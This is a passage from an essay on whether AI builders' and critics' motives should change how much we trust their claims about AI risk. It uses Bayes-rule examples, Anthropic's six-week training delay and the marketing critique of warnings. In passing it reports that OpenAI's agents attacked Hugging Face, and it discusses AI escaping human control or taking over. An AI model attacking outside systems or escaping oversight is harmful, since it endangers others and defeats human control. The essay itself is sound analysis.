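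The argument from benefits is therefore strongest when extra time would achieve nothing. Amodei takes this view of the pause that many people called for in 2023. He thinks the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how stronger ones go wrong, and compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal about this from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his conclusion when he thought the facts had changed, as one would hope if his reason is sincere. But the earlier conclusion also suited a young company trying to build AI, so a sceptic may still wonder whether his reason was sincere in 2023.

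Builders misuse the argument from AI's benefits when they compare AI with no AI at all. Hardly any of the signatories wanted to give up AI for good, and the choice is usually between building it now and building it somewhat later. A cure for cancer would also be a weak reason to carry on if researchers could find it with narrower systems that pose no danger of escaping human control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei keeps opening with AI's great potential and the claim that all will be well if everyone does their job, and that he asserts this without argument.

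Even if the expected benefits of building AI outweigh the risks, that doesn't settle who should decide. Most of the people who would bear the risk don't work for AI companies, and some wouldn't accept a 5% chance of death in exchange for better medicine.

### A small part

The signatories include recruiters, an account executive and a content producer, as well as people who train models. Someone who sends invoices at an AI company can reasonably think that her work doesn't endanger anyone. So can an engineer who adapts a finished model to read X-rays, unless the income from such products pays for the next, more dangerous model.

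A small share of a very large harm can still be large. Mowshowitz reproduces a count of 26,259 people across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI staff. If together they add 5 percentage points to the chance of extinction, an equal share is about 2 in a million, or some 15,000 expected deaths per employee. The real shares are surely unequal, since a chief scientist contributes far more than a receptionist, but a recruiter who brings in ten excellent engineers may contribute more than any one of them.

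In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers. Each presses a button that increases every victim's pain by too little for the victim to notice, but together they cause agony. Parfit thought each torturer acts wrongly, because what matters is what they do together. An AI builder might answer that the torturers know they are causing pain, whereas she thinks her company will probably do good. That is a fair reply, but it defends her work by its expected benefits rather than by how small her part is.

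People who call themselves minor contributors to a possible AI catastrophe should also call themselves minor contributors to any cure for cancer that AI helps find. It is suspicious if they describe their role as larger when discussing the benefits.

### Six weeks

If the justifications were sincere, a change in the facts should sometimes change what people do. Amodei signed the July statement, and in September he wrote that companies must slow how fast they make models more capable, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought every company should treat the attack as its own failure. He promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and wrote in November that the evaluators had started work.

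On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had. He added that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that more than 100 staff were also moving to safety work and that Amodei was asking Congress for rules.

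He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is short compared with the extra year or two he had hoped for in September, so the delay may set Anthropic back considerably in a close race and still do little to reduce the danger.

The delay is some evidence that belief affects conduct, because a company that cared only about winning would be reluctant to give up a month and a half. But better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property from theft, so the company might have wanted part of the delay even if nobody there feared extinction. Moving researchers away from capabilities is harder to explain that way. OpenAI's record is mixed too. It paused training after the Hugging Face attack, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that companies might have to pace development. But on 28 August, according to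 Nolan, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

January will be a better test of Anthropic than November was. If the company's alignment and security still fall short of the standard it set, and it waits again without knowing for how long, the standard is a real condition for going ahead. If it starts on schedule whatever its researchers find, the delay was only a fixed postponement. Outsiders will be able to tell which is true only if Anthropic publishes the standard, or if the evaluators now working inside the company can report on whether it was met.

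## How far should a builder's motives lower our trust in what they say about risk?

Even if somebody could prove that Tomas doubts the danger because he has spent his career on AI, AI might still be safe. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. Van der Breggen (2011) gives the example that he learned from his parents that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, which is no reason to doubt it. He also quotes C. S. Lewis, who complained that people in his day explained why a man was wrong without first showing that he was.

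Still, everyone gives some weight to where a claim comes from. According to *The Genetic Fallacy*, an online essay, people trust a chess computer's move because they know how the program searches for it, although they can't check the search themselves. Most people who listen to AI experts can't check the experts' reasoning either, so they also rely on what they know about its source.

Klement (2002) argues in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that when we believe something because an expert does, we assume the expert has a reliable way of finding out. Evidence that he believes what he wants to believe undermines that assumption, so we lose our reason for agreeing with him. It would give us a reason to think he is wrong only if his method produced false beliefs more often than true ones, and wishful thinking usually isn't that unreliable. Even a toy that answers yes or no at random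 is right about half the time. A builder's motives can therefore remove our reason to be reassured by what he says about risk, but they are not evidence that AI is dangerous.

### What a reassurance is worth

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much of the reassurance is left. If 200 of 1,000 lines of research are dangerous and 800 are safe, then before any expert has spoken, the chance that a given one is dangerous is 20%.

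An unbiased expert who examines them all makes some mistakes. She says "safe" about 60 of the 200 dangerous ones (30%) and 720 of the 800 safe ones (90%). When she says "safe", the chance of danger is 60 in 780, or about 8%. She says "dangerous" about the other 140 dangerous ones and 80 safe ones, so after a warning the chance of danger is 140 in 220, or about 64%.

A second expert knows just as much but wants the work to be safe. Out of 200 dangerous cases and 800 safe ones, he says "safe" about 160 of the dangerous cases (80%) and 792 of the safe ones (99%). After he says "safe", the chance of danger is 160 in 952, or about 17%. He says "dangerous" about only 40 dangerous cases and 8 safe ones, so after his warning the chance of danger is 40 in 48, or about 83%.

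| Chance that the work is dangerous, starting from 20% | After "safe" | After "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased expert | 8% | 64% |
| Expert motivated to reassure | 17% | 83% |

The percentages are invented, but they show why a listener can learn very little from a motivated expert's reassurance. If the expert would say "safe" whatever he found, hearing him say it would leave the figure at exactly 20%.

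Listeners rarely know which kind of expert they are hearing. If they think the two kinds are equally likely, hearing "safe" lowers the figure to about 13%. It also raises the chance that the speaker is the motivated kind, but only from 50% to 55%, because unbiased experts say "safe" most of the time too. A reassuring opinion is therefore weak evidence of a motive. Accusers need other evidence, as they had with Robert Kehoe, who vouched for leaded petrol while the industry paid for his laboratory.

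Reassurance from ten experts can be worth more than reassurance from one, but only if they make their mistakes independently. If they do, ten motivated experts who all said "safe" would lower the chance of danger to about 3%. But colleagues with the same training, employer and hopes will tend to overlook the same things, so their agreement may be worth little more than one opinion.

### When an insider warns

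The 83% figure assumes that the motive reduces false alarms by a larger proportion than true warnings. In the example, false alarms fall from 80 to 8, while true warnings fall from 140 to 40. This is plausible if people who would rather not believe in the danger speak up only when the evidence is strong, since strong evidence of danger is rare when there is no danger.

If the motive suppresses some true warnings but no false ones, 40 true warnings and 80 false ones would remain, and a warning would raise the chance of danger to only 33%. That could happen if the insiders who speak out are mostly people who worry easily or have fallen out with their employers.

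Jacob Coxon gave up shares by leaving Anthropic when he did, which is good evidence that he meant what he said. It is less clear that this sacrifice makes him right. Klement describes a politician whose position on gun control costs her campaign contributions. People may admire her courage, but it would be a fallacy to conclude from it that her position is correct.

The weight we give Coxon's belief should depend on what he was able to see. Marcus dismisses extinction by 2030 as fantasy, but he defends Coxon against false stories about how long he worked at Anthropic and an unsupported claim that he was a Democratic operative. Marcus thinks Coxon can testify to how people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but that some of Coxon's other claims lie outside his expertise. Senior staff at Anthropic confirmed much of what Coxon said about opinion there. Working on pretraining may also have taught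 him how fast models are improving, but it gave him no special knowledge of whether a superintelligent system would try to kill people.

It can be hard to tell whether a person's motives would lead them to overstate a risk or understate it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and turn out safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Pride in his earlier forecast would have led him to play down the danger, so his warning seems more credible. But he has also spent his career on alignment, which matters more if the danger is real, and that could lead him to overstate it.

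### The people who sound the alarm

AI safety researchers have jobs because other people think AI may be dangerous. Campaigners depend on donations, and authors sell books. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* says that for the worst of the people warning about AI, panic about it is "their product, their main career, and their source of income". It names Tristan Harris, a campaigner, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years. Yoshua Bengio's LawZero relies partly on governments that take his warnings seriously.

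Professional identity also affects both sides. A safety researcher who became convinced that AI was harmless would have to ask what her years of work had been for, just as a builder would if he became convinced that it was deadly. She would also have to face her colleagues. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the reaction to the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the strongest models. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures and angry criticism from many people who work on AI policy, and it revealed an "identity-based conflict" between those most concerned about the harm AI already does and those most concerned about what powerful AI might do later. Where that conflict is bitter, a person who changes sides can lose friends, and Kahan expects people in that situation to read evidence with their group in mind.

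In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng says he has seen people make mild statements about the dangers of AI, get attention and praise for them, and become more alarmist over time. He says they then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said. He gives no figures, so readers can't tell how common this is, but it is plausible. In several of the experiments on escalation, people favoured a course of action more when they had chosen it themselves. The doomsday group in *When Prophecy Fails* would be a poor comparison, because most of its members seem to have dropped their prediction.

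People may also see intentions where there are none. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, describes a theory that uses this tendency to explain religious belief. According to the theory, missing a hidden enemy was a much worse mistake for our ancestors than imagining one, so evolution left people too quick to sense that somebody is there. A sceptic could give the same explanation for a researcher who suspects a model of plotting because of its odd output. This would not prove the suspicion wrong, because people who sensed an enemy were sometimes right.

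Another charge is that ageing scientists warn about AI out of status anxiety, because companies with enormous budgets have taken over their field and a warning makes them important again. This may be true of some individuals, but it can't explain why the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award disagree about the risk. LeCun is as eminent as Hinton and Bengio and has seen the same companies overtake the universities, but he says he isn't worried.

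The same calculation applies to experts who are motivated to warn. Suppose one such expert says "dangerous" about 98% of the dangerous lines of research and 60% of the safe ones. Her warning raises the chance that a line is dangerous from 20% to only 29%. If she says a line is safe, the chance falls to about 1%. A listener should therefore discount a campaigner's general alarm about as heavily as a chief executive's general optimism, and pay close attention when a campaigner says a particular fear is exaggerated.

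Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answer such charges in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they warned against a race to build smarter-than-human AI years before today's companies existed, and had no corporate incentives to do so. They told Sam Altman and Elon Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish, and advised Dario Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against relentlessly scaling up AI systems. This is a good answer to the charge that they were selling a company's products, but it doesn't address the other motives. They have given their careers to an institute built around the warning and published a book whose title would make it hard for them to change their minds.

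Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a chief executive's motives are slight evidence of how far to trust him and almost no evidence about the danger. That is right for anyone who can follow the technical arguments. But most people can't follow all of them and have to decide whom to believe, so motives matter more for them than Yudkowsky and Soares allow.

### Warnings as marketing

When Coxon resigned in September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Evan Hubinger then posted publicly that AI might kill everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw his post, which came weeks before a sale that could value the company at $2 trillion, as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing. Those readings make opposite assumptions about whether the post helped Anthropic.

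Some critics think that AI builders' warnings about risk serve the builders' own interests. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defines "criti-hype" as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, thinks that tales of rogue AI bring press coverage and impress investors. According to Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), insiders who warn of extinction are saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Ng adds that companies have used fear to press governments for rules that would burden their competitors, including those who give their models away.

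Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, makes a more careful claim in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement, whatever the speaker intends. If AI could end civilisation, he jokes, it can surely handle some emails. A warning probably can work this way, because the same ability that would make a system dangerous would make it valuable. But a warning's usefulness as advertising has no bearing on whether it is true.

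A fair amount of evidence counts against the stronger claim that companies invented the danger or promote it to sell their products. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the public-relations story is "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades, according to openparliament.ca. Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning supports his point. Krueger allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, and the age of the concerns doesn't rule out companies exploiting them now.

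Several of the executives with most to gain from AI have played down its dangers, which suggests that talk of extinction isn't good for business. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, told The New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon have both dismissed the idea of an AI takeover. Companies' advertisements don't dwell on the danger either. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and describes themes such as efficiency and empowerment. Those were aimed at customers, however, and a warning might still appeal to investors.

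Warnings can also cost a company money. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after Coxon's resignation, the technology investor David Sacks called for Anthropic's share sale to be paused. If Anthropic had planned the publicity, it would have been taking a large risk with its own share sale.

Altman's record is harder to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he testified to Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, disinformation and jobs among his concerns but did not mention that threat. A critic may say he cited the danger to attract recruits and money, then stopped mentioning it when lawmakers might act on it. He may instead have become less worried, or thought that senators would not take him seriously.

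Jones also complains that people in the industry have been announcing imminent risks for years and that none has come to pass. Whether that counts against them depends on what they predicted. If the chance of extinction within ten years were 10%, a little below Hubinger's estimate, and spread evenly, the chance of surviving the first three years would be about 97%, so surviving them would be almost no evidence against him. Forecasts of lesser events are easier to check, and Jones has a stronger case against people who predicted a specific event by a specific date.

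### A motive for every opinion

The examples so far make it easy to explain away anybody.

| Who is speaking, and what they say | A motive that a critic can supply |
|---|---|
| A builder says AI is safe | Protecting a career and a product |
| A builder says AI is dangerous | Advertising how powerful the product is |
| A safety researcher says AI is dangerous | Keeping the field funded |
| A safety researcher says the danger is exaggerated | Hoping for a job at a frontier AI company |
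| A campaigner against AI's present harms says extinction is hype | Winning attention back for her own cause |

The last row applies to Jones, whose article appeared on the website of a group that campaigns against AI's everyday harms. That doesn't make him wrong. If a critic would have called Hinton biased whether he warned or reassured, Hinton's warning is no evidence that he is biased. The same explanations would fit climate scientists and oil companies equally well, yet climate scientists are right about the warming.

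In *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander notes that critics could accuse him of a conservative bias, as a well-off white man, or of a liberal one, as a Jewish psychiatrist in San Francisco. He adds that people notice bias mainly when it works against them, citing a study in which partisans watched a video about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict that its makers had tried to keep neutral. Viewers on each side thought it favoured the other.

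Being close to a question also gives people both a stake in the answer and knowledge of the subject, and the two effects are hard to separate. A teacher debating teachers' pay has more at stake than a plumber but also knows more about teaching. Alexander admits that he has no principle for deciding when the person most affected deserves more trust and when less, and he suspects that most people choose whichever rule helps their own side. Critics of AI companies do this when they quote one insider's warning as expert testimony and dismiss the next insider's reassurance as self-interest. The calculation above can justify treating the two somewhat differently, but only for someone with reason to think that the insider's motive suppresses false alarms.

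### Using the argument fairly

Alexander still thinks it is sometimes fair to mention a bias, such as when the listener doesn't know about it, when someone has measured it, or when a less biased source is available. Learning that a drug company ran the trial of its own drug is useful because people can then look for an independent trial. Telling a builder that he is a builder tells him nothing new. For AI, a less biased source might be an outside evaluator whose income doesn't depend on the result, although evaluators also get more work when people are worried.

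Anyone who discounts builders' reassurances should also discount the warnings of people whose careers depend on the danger. The discounts needn't be equal, because a builder with valuable shares has more at stake than an academic with a modest grant, but the same standard should apply to both. The experiment in which builders and outsiders judge an alarming study would be fairer if it also included safety researchers and a second study with reassuring results. Each group might be harsher on the study that conflicts with its own interests.

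An accuser should also say beforehand what would prove the accusation wrong. Someone who thinks a company's warnings are marketing could predict that its staff give lower estimates of the danger in private than in public, and that the warnings become more frequent when the company is raising money. If private messages released in a lawsuit showed that the staff were just as frightened among themselves, the accuser would have to withdraw the accusation. Researchers could also test Ng's theory about consistency by asking worried experts now which findings would reassure them, then waiting to see whether any appear. If experts who had published high estimates then lowered them less than equally worried colleagues who had never gone public, Ng would probably be right.

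Proving a builder's motive does not answer his technical arguments. Koçak and colleagues break LeCun's optimism into separate premises. One is that advances in AI will spread through the industry quickly enough that nobody gains a lasting decisive advantage. Another is that people will have AI assistants at least as clever as any system that tries to manipulate them, and that these assistants will filter out the attempts much as a spam filter does. Roman Yampolskiy, who argues the other side, relies on the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. People can investigate all of these premises without knowing anything about the career of whoever proposed them.

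*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* follows the order Lewis recommended. It first argues that sincere experts are wrong to believe in the danger, because humans have never gone extinct and any estimate should therefore start from zero. It then asks why they believe in it. The argument against them is poor. Only a species that has survived can look back at its record, so the record would look the same however great the danger had been. And under Bayes' rule, a person who starts at exactly zero will stay there whatever evidence arrives.
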